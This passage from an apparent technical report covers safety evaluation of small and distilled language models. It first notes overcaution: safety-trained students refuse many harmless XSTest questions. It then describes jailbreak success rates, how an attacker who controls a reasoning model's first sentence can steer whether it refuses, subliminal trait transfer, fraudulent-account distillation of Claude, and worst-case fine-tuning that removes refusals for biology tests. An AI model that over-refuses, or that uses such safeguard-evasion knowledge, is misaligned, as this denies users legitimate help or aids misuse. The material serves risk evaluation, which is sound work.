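Xiao and colleagues, who proposed the Densing Law, reached a much less favourable conclusion about distillation a month before R1. They compared several compressed models with the larger models they were made from. Meta had made small Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B (cutting out its less useful parts) and then distilling from it. Google had distilled Gemma 2 9B and 2B from Gemma 2 27B. Only Gemma 2 9B had a higher capability density than the larger model it came from. Xiao and colleagues suggested that developers had not trained the others for long enough after compressing them.

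The two findings are compatible because they use different comparisons. For example, a parent with 8 billion parameters that performs like a 16-billion-parameter reference model would have a density of 2. A student with 4 billion parameters that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model would have a density of 1.5. The student's density is lower than its parent's, but it may still perform better than any 4-billion-parameter model trained without a teacher.

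DeepSeek, by contrast, kept each student at the size of its starting model, so any improvement in score raises density. Xiao and colleagues measured only base models, so their results don't cover a model like DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student. A reviewer can infer little about capability from the word "distilled" on a model card unless the developer also states what the student started from and how much training followed.

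### Why refusals can go missing

Of DeepSeek's 804,745 samples, three-quarters are mathematics and programming, 20,519 are science and logic, and 177,812 are in a general category that includes creative writing, question answering and role-play. DeepSeek lists no safety category. The general data, part of which came from an earlier model's training set, may include some refusals. For the reasoning problems, DeepSeek kept only samples with correct answers, which would have excluded refusals.

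DeepSeek also collected the reasoning samples from a version of R1 that had not yet been rewarded for harmless answers. It trained R1 in several stages and added that reward only in the last one, using a safety model built from 106,000 labelled prompts.

Most of the students also had few refusals to lose, because five of the six started from base models and developers usually train models to refuse only after pre-training. The 70-billion-parameter student started from a finished chat model, so the likely danger is that it gradually lost refusals, which can happen even when the fine-tuning data is harmless.

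R1, the teacher model, was not very safe by itself. In DeepSeek's own tests, it gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the harmful questions, and to 85.9% after the testers reworded them as jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past refusals. DeepSeek's risk control system, which checks requests and answers from outside the model, cut those figures to 8.5% and 4.3%. Training a student model on R1's answers does not give it this system, so the safety record of R1 as an online service does not apply to the student.

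### What tests of students have found

A fair test would put the same harmful requests to a student, its starting model and its teacher. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) did part of this test by comparing three models before and after distillation. All three already had refusal training: Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers fine-tuned each one on a teacher's refusals, which should have made it safer, but jailbreaks then succeeded more often against all three, with the largest increase for Gemma.

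The wording of the refusals seems to have been part of the problem. In an experiment the researchers called preliminary, they used only simple refusals, and the jailbreak success rate fell by 1.71 points for Qwen3 and 6.67 points for Llama 3 but still rose by 6.98 points for Gemma. They also cite concurrent work in which matching the teacher's probabilities did more damage than copying its answers, so a richer distillation method is not necessarily safer.

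*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) compared models distilled from a teacher's reasoning with models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. It measured the share of harmful answers they gave to two sets of harmful prompts, as judged by a separate safety model. Some models did reasonably well, but a large share were highly vulnerable to attack. In the weaker models, the probability of refusing dropped suddenly just before the final answer, even where the earlier reasoning had leaned towards a refusal. The training method alone is therefore not enough to predict how a reasoning model will behave.

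Even when a student refuses, it may do so less reliably. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) compared gpt-oss-20b with DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student. Whether the student refused depended on the opening sentence of its reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b's decision developed more gradually. The paper suggests that a student imitating a teacher's reasoning may learn the form of deliberation without all of its function. This is only one possible cause, since the two models also differ in size, design and training data. If this explanation is right, an attacker who controls the student's first sentence can largely decide whether it refuses, and anyone running the model on their own computer has that control.

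### Restoring refusals, and the cost

Developers can add safety examples during or after distillation. This often helps somewhat, but it can have serious drawbacks. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student alongside two versions that other teams had trained for safety, SafePATH and STAR-1. The test scattered the pieces of a harmful request through a long document, so the model had to work out what the user wanted. Both safety-trained versions did better than the original, but neither refused reliably.

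The SafePATH and STAR-1 models also refused many harmless questions. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that can sound dangerous, the refusal rate was 1.6% for the original student, 41.2% for SafePATH and 36.4% for STAR-1. A developer who reported only the improvement on harmful requests would omit this increase in refusals of harmless ones.

Reasoning can also suffer. All the students in the multilingual jailbreak study got worse at GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and switching to simple refusals didn't help. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a similar trade-off when the teacher comes from another model family. Training DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student on safety data from Qwen3 8B improved its safety by 25.3%, but reasoning declined noticeably in every cross-family pairing.

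*ThinkSafe* proposes that the student write its own safety examples. The developer instructs the student to refuse harmful requests, collects its answers, and then trains it on them without the instruction. Because the answers are in the student's own style, training disturbs its reasoning less. The method requires the student to recognise harmful requests when prompted to, which a very weak student may not be able to do.

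Another option is on-policy distillation. *SafeSteer* (2026) uses as its teacher a version of the model steered so strongly towards refusal that it refuses nearly everything, including almost all of 805 harmless instructions. The students trained with its feedback did not become this restrictive in any of the four models tested. A teacher can therefore pass on useful behaviour even when it refuses too much to be used as a product.

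For an open-weight release, these repairs mainly protect ordinary users, because someone determined to misuse the model can train the refusals away again. The student's capabilities matter more to the release decision, and distillation can sometimes help the developer here.

### When a student leaves an ability behind

Unlearning is training meant to remove an ability from a finished model. It usually hides the ability more than it removes it, and a few steps of fine-tuning bring it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found a way to make the removal last longer. They trained a randomly initialised student, which had learned nothing beforehand, to imitate a model that had been through unlearning. The student learned the behaviour they wanted but not the removed ability.

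This is probably because a student learns from the teacher's outputs, so knowledge that remains in the teacher's parameters but no longer affects its answers does not pass to the student. Lee and colleagues also developed a version called UNDO, which adds random noise to a copy of the unlearned model and then trains the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one. UNDO made unlearning more robust on WMDP, the benchmark of weapons-related knowledge whose biology questions O'Brien and colleagues used to test data filtering.

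Whether distilling from an unlearned teacher helps depends on the student's starting point. DeepSeek's students started from models that Alibaba or Meta had already pre-trained, and an unlearned teacher would not have removed anything those models had learned. A developer can claim this protection only if the student began from random parameters or, as in UNDO, from a sufficiently damaged copy of the teacher, and if the student's other training data was free of the dangerous material.

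### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The opposite worry is that a student picks up something that nobested can see in the data. In the original experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers, which contained no references to cats. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats, and it also wrote like a cat lover.

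Cloud and colleagues found this reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it with Qwen2.5 7B. Another team later found it with Gemma 3 4B. The effect largely disappears when the teacher and student have different base models. One explanation is that models with the same starting parameters respond to a small change in similar ways, so training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output moves it towards all of the teacher's altered state.

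If an unwanted trait can pass between models this way, developers won't find it by reading the training data for harmful content. But the models must share a base, which limits the danger for small models because a large flagship and its small student normally start with different parameters. The danger is more relevant when a developer generates data with a modified version of the same small model, as *ThinkSafe* does for a good purpose.

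The 2026 paper goes further and attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small number of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is correct, developers who train all of a student's parameters have less to worry about. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is hard to check whether LoRA also explains the GPT results.

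### Copying closed models without permission

In the cases so far, the teacher's developer either did the distilling or published the weights. In 2026, several American organisations accused Chinese companies of distilling closed models on a large scale. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

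Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes distillation campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba and says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Those families include some of the year's strongest small open models. But Qwen3.5-27B was released in February, so any Claude data used to train it must predate the exchanges Anthropic counted. The report also doesn't specify which sizes of Qwen were trained on the data.

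These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the laboratories it accuses. But the reported number of exchanges is more than enough for distillation, since DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 samples for all six of its student models.

Anthropic says, based on its own research, that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is plausible if the student already has the relevant knowledge from pre-training and the teacher improves its reasoning. It would not contradict Lee and colleagues, whose student had no such knowledge to build on. Anthropic also says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer, which is believable because they include filters that run outside the model, much like DeepSeek's risk control system. Anthropic gives no test scores for either claim.

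A teacher model's safeguards can still limit what others copy from it. According to Anthropic, before releasing GLM-5.3, researchers at Zhipu (Z.AI) tried to collect cybersecurity solutions from Claude Fable but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. They then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards.

The American government made similar accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. Some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among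 Moonshot's sources, so a small open model can also be a teacher, and using it doesn't require a fraudulent account.

Chinese commentators reject the accusations. In June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a common industry technique and the allegations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate in itself but objects to fraud and lack of permission. These don't affect how dangerous the resulting model is, but they make the developer less likely to say where the model's abilities came from.

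### Asking about a model's lineage

A reviewer should first check which model the student started from and whether that model had refusal training. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student started from a base model with little or no such training. If the developer claims that the student lacks a dangerous ability because the teacher lacked it, the reviewer also needs to know whether the student started from random parameters.

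Evaluators need to know the teacher's exact name and version, because a version from before safety training may behave quite differently from the finished product. Meta can provide this for Muse Glimmer, which it distilled from its own Muse Spark, and it can test the teacher with the safeguards off. A developer that copied another company's closed model usually can't do either, so it can't use the teacher's results as a reliable upper limit for the student.

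The reviewer should next ask how many of the prompts were harmful, how the teacher answered them, and whether the developer deliberately collected material on biology or cybersecurity. A data set with no dangerous content gives some reassurance about the student's specific knowledge but very little about its general reasoning. The reviewer should also ask what training followed distillation, since reinforcement learning raised one of R1's students to R1's level in mathematics.

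Many developers will answer only some of these questions, and a few may not know the answers, especially if they bought data from a reseller. The reviewer can still ask for the student to be tested on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound similar, and for the starting model and teacher to be given the same tests where possible. An undisclosed teacher is a reason to test dangerous capabilities more thoroughly, however small the student is.

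## Measuring the model with extra reasoning time and tools

Most published benchmark scores measure how often a model is right when it answers each question once. But someone running a small model at home can let it reason for longer, ask it the same question hundreds of times, or connect it to programs that test its work, for little more than the cost of electricity. The computation a model uses while answering is called test-time compute, and a small model's score can depend heavily on it.

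The score of gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025 depends on its reasoning effort setting. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports 72.1% at medium effort, while OpenAI reported 91.7% at high effort with the same weights.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) divides methods for using extra reasoning time into three groups: extending one line of reasoning, producing many complete answers, and searching among partial answers. Tools can supplement all three.

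### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model normally stops thinking when it writes a special marker. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) blocked that marker and added the word "Wait", which made the model continue and often correct its own mistake. This raised their s1-32B model's score on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of only two correct answers on a 30-problem test. Scores levelled off after about six extensions, and blocking the marker too often could trap the model in repetitive loops.

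Training made a bigger difference. The starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scored 26.7% on the same problems. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned it on s1K, the 1,000 worked problems mentioned earlier. The solutions came from one of Google's Gemini models, and only about half were correct. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors. Someone who downloads a model that doesn't reason at length can therefore train it to do so with very little compute.

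The Chinese company Weibo spent $7,800 on training VibeThinker-1.5B from an existing base model, and the model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 4.3% to 74.4%. The original DeepSeek-R1, which is over 400 times larger, scored 70.0%.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *VibeThinker-3B* that its successor, which has 3 billion parameters, scored 94.3% on AIME 2026, almost the same as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the new model scored 80.2% and gpt-oss-20b scored 61.0%. On GPQA Diamond it scored 70.2%, below DeepSeek V3.2's 82.4%, as expected of a model with little room for facts. Weibo tested its own model and took most of the other scores from published reports. VibeThinker-3B also passed 123 of 128 first submissions to programming contests held in April and May 2026, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its scores.

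### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the probability that they all fail. With a success rate of 5% and 60 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. A model that looks nearly useless on a single-answer test would almost always produce a solution, provided that something can recognise it.

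*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with automatic tests for checking each fix. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. On programming contest problems, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 0.02% with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000.

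The formula assumes that every fault has the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, so it would have predicted that nearly 100% would be fixed after 250 attempts. The actual figure was 56%, because some tasks are much harder than others. An average success rate of 5%, for example, could mean that the model solves one task in ten half the time and never solves the rest. Sixty attempts at each task would then solve about 10% of them, not the 95% that the formula predicts.

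Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *When More Sampling Hurts* that applying the formula to an average p gives an upper limit. They also found that repeated attempts at the same problem were close to independent, so the formula works much better when testers measure p separately for each task.

Agents, which are models that act through software over many steps, can also fail on the same tasks because they share a prompt or a faulty setup. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested two agents running the same model. They failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of missions, and both failed on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Some of the overlap probably came from missions that were hard for any agent. Using different models reduced the overlap but didn't eliminate it, so someone misusing small models may get more from several different ones than from many copies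 of one.

### Recognising a success

Code is the easiest case, because a program can run each attempt and test whether it works. When no such check exists, people usually take the most common answer. Brown and colleagues found that 100 attempts by Llama 3 8B included a correct answer to 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems, and 10,000 attempts did so for 98.4%. But the accuracy of the best automatic method for choosing one answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. When a model's most common answer is wrong, more attempts only make a majority vote more likely to select it.

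A weak checker sets a limit too. Let f be the probability that a wrong answer passes the check, and suppose that every right answer passes. The share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)·f)

When p is 5%, this share is 84% if f is 1% and 51% if f is 5%. The formula does not include the number of attempts, so making more attempts cannot improve the share.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same problem with real software tests. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the basic tests but failed more thorough ones. Some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however many times they tried. When accepting a faulty program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

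A language model can be a much worse checker. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites one that had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2% on a mathematics test. If p were 5%, only about 12% of the answers it accepted would be right.

The gain from repeated attempts should therefore be largest where a computer can test the result, and smallest where the test needs a laboratory. If each laboratory trial takes two weeks, 60 consecutive trials take more than two years, and each one uses up materials and risks discovery. Software that predicts experimental results can serve as a partial checker, but its false positives also limit the gain.

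VibeThinker-3B shows a milder version of this difference. Weibo had the model make 32 attempts at each problem, list five key claims from each attempt and try to disprove them. Weibo then weighted each attempt's vote by the fifth power of the share of its claims that survived, so one failed claim cut its weight to about a third. The procedure raised the score on HMMT, a mathematics competition, from 89.3% to 95.4%. On GPQA Diamond, where a missing fact is harder to detect by reasoning, the score rose only from 70.2% to 72.9%.

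### Searching among unfinished solutions

One early mistake can ruin a model's whole attempt. Search methods score partial solutions and continue only from the strong ones. The scores come from a second model, often called a process reward model, which estimates how likely each step is to lead to a correct answer.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment, which tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on school competition problems. It studied search and repeated revision separately, and chose each method's settings according to how hard the problem was. These settings included which search algorithm to use and how to divide the attempts between revising one answer and starting new ones. Adjusting them this way could match the results of the usual method, picking the best of many answers, while using about a quarter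 of the computation.

They also compared the model with one about 14 times larger that answered once, giving both the same total computation, including training. Because the small model cost less to train, it could spend the savings on answering. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the small one can use

M + 3(M − 1)/R

times its normal computation per answer. R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number of training tokens. With M at 14, the multiplier is about 258 when R is 0.16, but only 16 when R is 22.

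The small model usually did better on easy and medium questions. On the hardest ones, extra computation helped very little and the larger model did better. The larger model also did better when R was high, which is closer to the situation of someone who downloads a finished model and spends no computation on training. But a person whose graphics card can't hold the larger model may not care which is more efficient, and could leave the small one running for a week.

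*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters, guided by search, beat one with 405 billion on a mathematics test. The best search method depended heavily on the reward model, which also has to run but isn't counted in the 1 billion parameters.

### Puzzle skill at very small size

Some networks far smaller than any useful chatbot can solve difficult puzzles. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that links the grids in each pair and applies it to a new grid. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the Tiny Recursive Model scored 8%.

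*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the network drafts an answer and then revises it up to 16 times. Repeated attempts also raise its score. In the usual procedure for such models, which *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) describes, the network solves many altered copies of each puzzle, a vote among the resulting answers selects two to submit, and the task counts as solved if either is right.

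Pathway, an AI company, reported a similar result in August 2026 for BDH-CQ, a model with 150 million parameters. TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT* reports that it scored 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.0007 per task. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97% to 98% at about $0.50 to $0.60 per task.

These results don't indicate general ability. The Tiny Recursive Model learned from examples of one kind of puzzle, and its input and output are both grids. It has no store of facts about software or chemistry, and it can't take instructions in words. Using the design for another problem means training a new network on examples with known answers. Even so, Pathway plans to extend its approach to mathematics and the harder ARC tests. The two models show that a narrow skill may need very few parameters, but they pose little danger themselves.

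### Scaffolds and long tasks

A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks the results. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a scaffold, covered in a later section, that reviews code one file at a time. Scaffolds can help a small model achieve much more because they let it retry a failed step without starting over.

If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task in about 1% of runs. Sixty runs would give it roughly an even chance of at least one success and could take up to 1,200 steps. If the scaffold can detect a failed step and allows three tries at each step, the chance of completing a single run rises to 85%, with at most 60 steps. This requires the scaffold to detect every failure and the model to be able to undo it, and many real tasks allow neither.

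Without such checks, small differences in reliability add up. A model that is 99% reliable at each step finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time, compared with 90% for one that is 99.9% reliable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this by giving models the knowledge and the plan they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Larger models stayed accurate for many more steps, even though smaller ones were almost perfect on the first. Combining several parallel answers from a model did not help as much as making the model larger.

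*When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) reached a similar result with long household tasks. Larger models consistently did better in the same scaffold, though good structure made size matter less. Long tasks are also hard for larger models. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate fell from 96% to 4% on one group of tasks as the researchers made them longer. That model dates from 2025, and current frontier models can handle much longer tasks.

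### Against a stronger model

The most useful recent comparison is by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* They gave five inexpensive models up to two or four times the token allowance of a single answer, and compared them with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. The models were cheap to use but not small by the standard of one graphics card. One was gpt-oss-120b:

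| Tasks | gpt-oss-120b, one answer | gpt-oss-120b, best result with extra budget | Claude Opus 5.5, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 53.3% | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| Programming | 91.0% | 97.0% | 93.0% |
| Work across several apps | 9.4% | 1.9% | 92.5% |
| Work in a computer terminal | 0% | not run | 43.3% |

Extra attempts helped most in programming, where the models could run their code on sample tests. But Opus's score there rose to 99% once the testers supplied a missing software library. In mathematics and both kinds of agent work, none of the five models caught up with Opus, which used no extra attempts.

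In the app tasks, gpt-oss-120b often failed to produce a usable plan or choice in the format the scaffold required, so the work never started. The fall from 9.4% to 1.9% therefore does not mean that planning made the model less capable. The choice of checker also affected results. From the same sets of programs, running the sample tests led to 453 correct submissions out of 500, compared with 376 when the model judged its own programs.

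Larger models can also use extra computation. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that the best achievable result rose with the computation budget, although no single method was always best. Small models sometimes gain more, partly because they have more room to improve. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the largest gains among models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, some of which overtook larger ones. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and 70B equal computation, the 8B model produced at least one right answer more often on all three mathematics tests, but the 70B model nearly always did better on programming contests.

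A larger model usually stays ahead on hard or long tasks, but its lead does not reliably limit what a small model can do. A small model given 1,000 attempts can cross a danger threshold even if a larger model would need only ten.

### A test procedure

Testers should start with the model as someone misusing it would run it, with its refusals trained away and its reasoning effort at the highest setting. They should then raise the limit on reasoning length until the score stops improving and, for a looped model such as Inkling 2 Mini, try extra passes through the layers if the software allows it.

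The number of attempts should reflect what a determined person could afford. Inkling 2 Mini took about nine minutes per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, and at that speed one machine could make about 1,100 attempts in a week. A reasonable plan would be 100 attempts at every task and 1,000 at the few that matter most. If s of n attempts succeed, Brown and colleagues' method estimates the chance of at least one success in k attempts as

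1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Five successes in 100 attempts give a chance of about 42% for ten attempts. Testers should report this for each task, because an average hides the difference between tasks that are hard and tasks that are impossible for the model. Sixty failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of 5%, by the 3/n rule used earlier for releases, and at that rate the next 60 attempts would probably include a success.

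Each task needs at least three set-ups: the model alone, the model with code execution and document search, and the model in the best publicly available scaffold for that kind of work. Testers must first confirm that the scaffold works with the model, since a score of zero from a broken set-up is not evidence of safety. They should also vary the environment between attempts. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that on a fixed test, success in at least one of k attempts may only measure the ability to find one lucky sequence of actions that a program could replay. If a failed attempt would alert the target or use up scarce material in real life, testers should allow only as many attempts as a real attacker would get.

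Two rates are worth reporting for each set-up: how often at least one attempt matched the tester's answer key, and how often a method available to a real user picked out a correct attempt. If the first rate is much higher than the second, a better checker could make the model more dangerous without any change to its weights. Testers should also run an existing open model through the same tests with the same budgets, to show what the release would add.

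Testing can stop early if the model crosses the danger threshold. Otherwise, it should continue until doubling the number of attempts twice in a row produces no newly solved tasks, or until the budget exceeds what a plausible misuser could spend. A score based on voting may level off much sooner, but testing should continue while the model is still solving tasks for the first time.

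## Testing biological and persuasive capability with safeguards removed

As released, gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long questions about how people create biological threats, because it refused to answer them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI trained a version that did answer, and it scored above the company's estimate of about 20% for human experts. Some of the gain came from extra biology training and a web browser. Even so, a reviewer could not have judged the model's ability from the released version's score of zero.

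Since an attacker can remove those refusals, the altered version is the one whose ability matters for a release decision.

### What OpenAI did to gpt-oss-120b

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know the most that a capable attacker could get out of gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the attacker had skill in training models, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a model this good from scratch. For biology, they trained the model to stop refusing and to do as well as possible on relevant tasks, using a browser and material from human experts. They used OpenAI's training system for its own reasoning models, which few attackers could match.

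OpenAI's threshold for High capability in biology is meaningful help that would enable a novice to create a known biological threat. No written test measures that directly, so the team used four substitutes:

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating biological threats | about 20% | above |
| Multiple-choice questions on know-how that rarely appears in print | 63% (80th percentile) | above |
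| Fixing errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median) | below |
| Fixing errors in 52 unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below |

The altered model could answer difficult questions about biology, but it was worse than the median expert at finding what was wrong with a published protocol. OpenAI had added training data aimed at that weakness.

The main closed model in the comparison was o3, with its refusals removed. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High threshold. The altered gpt-oss-120b scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice test and lower on the other three. The team also ran four tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk. On those tests, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

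The other open models in the comparison were Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most of OpenAI's tests, at least one other open model scored close to gpt-oss-120b, but gpt-oss-120b was clearly ahead on the test of unpublished protocols, even before the extra training. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability. OpenAI also judged that releasing the weights would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and it released them.

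That second judgement is less solid than the first. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already get from them, though this errs on the side of caution. The judgement also depends on when the comparison was made. SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss-120b generally ahead of R1-0528, then the strongest open model it knew of. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while the study was still under way, and within a few weeks the same weights looked less significant.

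The worst-case estimate could also be too low. An attacker might build a better scaffold, or train the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. However, voting among many answers did not raise the scores.

All these results concern the 120-billion-parameter model. For gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI reports only general benchmarks and ordinary safety tests, with no worst-case fine-tuning, and the release relied on an inference from the larger model's results. In one set of realistic conversations about violent wrongdoing, 74.4% of gpt-oss-20b's answers were safe, compared with 81.7% of the larger model's. Such scores mostly reflect refusals, so they are weak evidence of biological ability.

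Wallace and colleagues write that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models could eventually reach the High capability level.

### How danger grows with size inside one family

The best evidence that dangerous ability rises with size inside a family comes from July 2025. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test that O'Brien and colleagues used to check data filtering. They measured compliance as the share of 283 harmful biology questions that a model answered instead of refusing. Then they multiplied the two:

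effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

As released, most of the Llama 3 models complied less than 5% of the time, so the product of compliance and accuracy stayed below 0.05 at nearly every size. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95% but hardly changed accuracy, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama 3 model to about 85% for the largest. At 95% compliance, the product would be 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. The Qwen2.5 models followed the same pattern.

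Tests of the released models would not have revealed this trend, because measured danger was about equally low at every size except 70 billion parameters, where the model complied more often.

The 30-point difference in accuracy probably understates how much more the largest model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. The smallest Llama 3 model scored only about nine points higher than that.

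Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the formula. It combines accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions with willingness to answer harmful open-ended ones, and a model may be less accurate on the harmful ones. They also studied only two model families, from roughly the same generation. Within those limits, parameter count predicted danger well.

### Newer small models on the same tests

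Few developers publish biology scores for small models on tests that allow a comparison with that study. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the fullest set, for a 32-billion-parameter programming model called CWM. Meta compared it with three larger open models from 2025:

| Test | CWM (32 billion) | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder (480 billion) | Llama 4 Maverick | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
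| WMDP-Bio | 78.1% | 86.3% | 83.2% | 86.4% | — |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 23.8% | 40.7% | 25.7% | 27.3% | 22.0% |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 31.2% | 48.1% | 33.2% | 39.4% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.7% | 47.4% | 38.5% | 41.8% | 33.0% |
| BioLP-Bench (mistakes in protocols) | 17.7% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 15.9% | — |

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology experiments. Meta used the 101 questions that need no images. Guessing works much less often on this test than on WMDP-Bio because a model has to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. With four statements, a random selection is right about one time in 16.

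CWM scored 78% on WMDP-Bio, below the largest Llama 3 model's score of about 85%, but it did well for its size. If accuracy rose evenly with the logarithm of size between the smallest and largest Llama 3 models, a Llama 3 model with 32 billion parameters, the same size as CWM, would score about 72%. The six-point difference between CWM and that estimate is only a rough guide because the two teams collected answers in different ways.

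Across model families, size was a poor predictor of troubleshooting skill. CWM was statistically tied with Qwen3-Coder on the virology test and scored higher on BioLP-Bench, although Qwen3-Coder has 15 times as many parameters. Both scored well below gpt-oss-120b, which is about a quarter of Qwen3-Coder's size.

Meta did no worst-case fine-tuning of CWM because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in training language models. That is a weak reason, because one expert can post an altered copy for everyone else to use. CWM's scores are better read as a minimum for what the model could do after such fine-tuning.

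Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a different kind of test in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*. They asked 32 models to write protein sequences, then used screening software to count how many looked like both real proteins and toxins. The rate was higher for gpt-oss-20b (18.4%) than for Llama 3.3 70B (12.7%), a larger model from the Safety Gap study. Within families, the rate still rose with size. It was 43.3% for gpt-oss-120b, and in the Qwen3 family it rose from 2.1% at 8 billion parameters to 3.5% at 14 billion and 11.6% at 30 billion.

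Quan and colleagues tested the released models, but both gpt-oss models refused less than 3% of the requests, so refusals barely affected their scores. The result is the closest thing to an outside check on OpenAI's inference, and it supports that inference because gpt-oss-20b's rate was less than half of gpt-oss-120b's. It doesn't show that either model can design a working toxin, since a sequence can pass the software and still be impossible to make or have no effect. The study also cut off each open model's answer at 2,048 tokens, which may have stopped some reasoning models before they finished.

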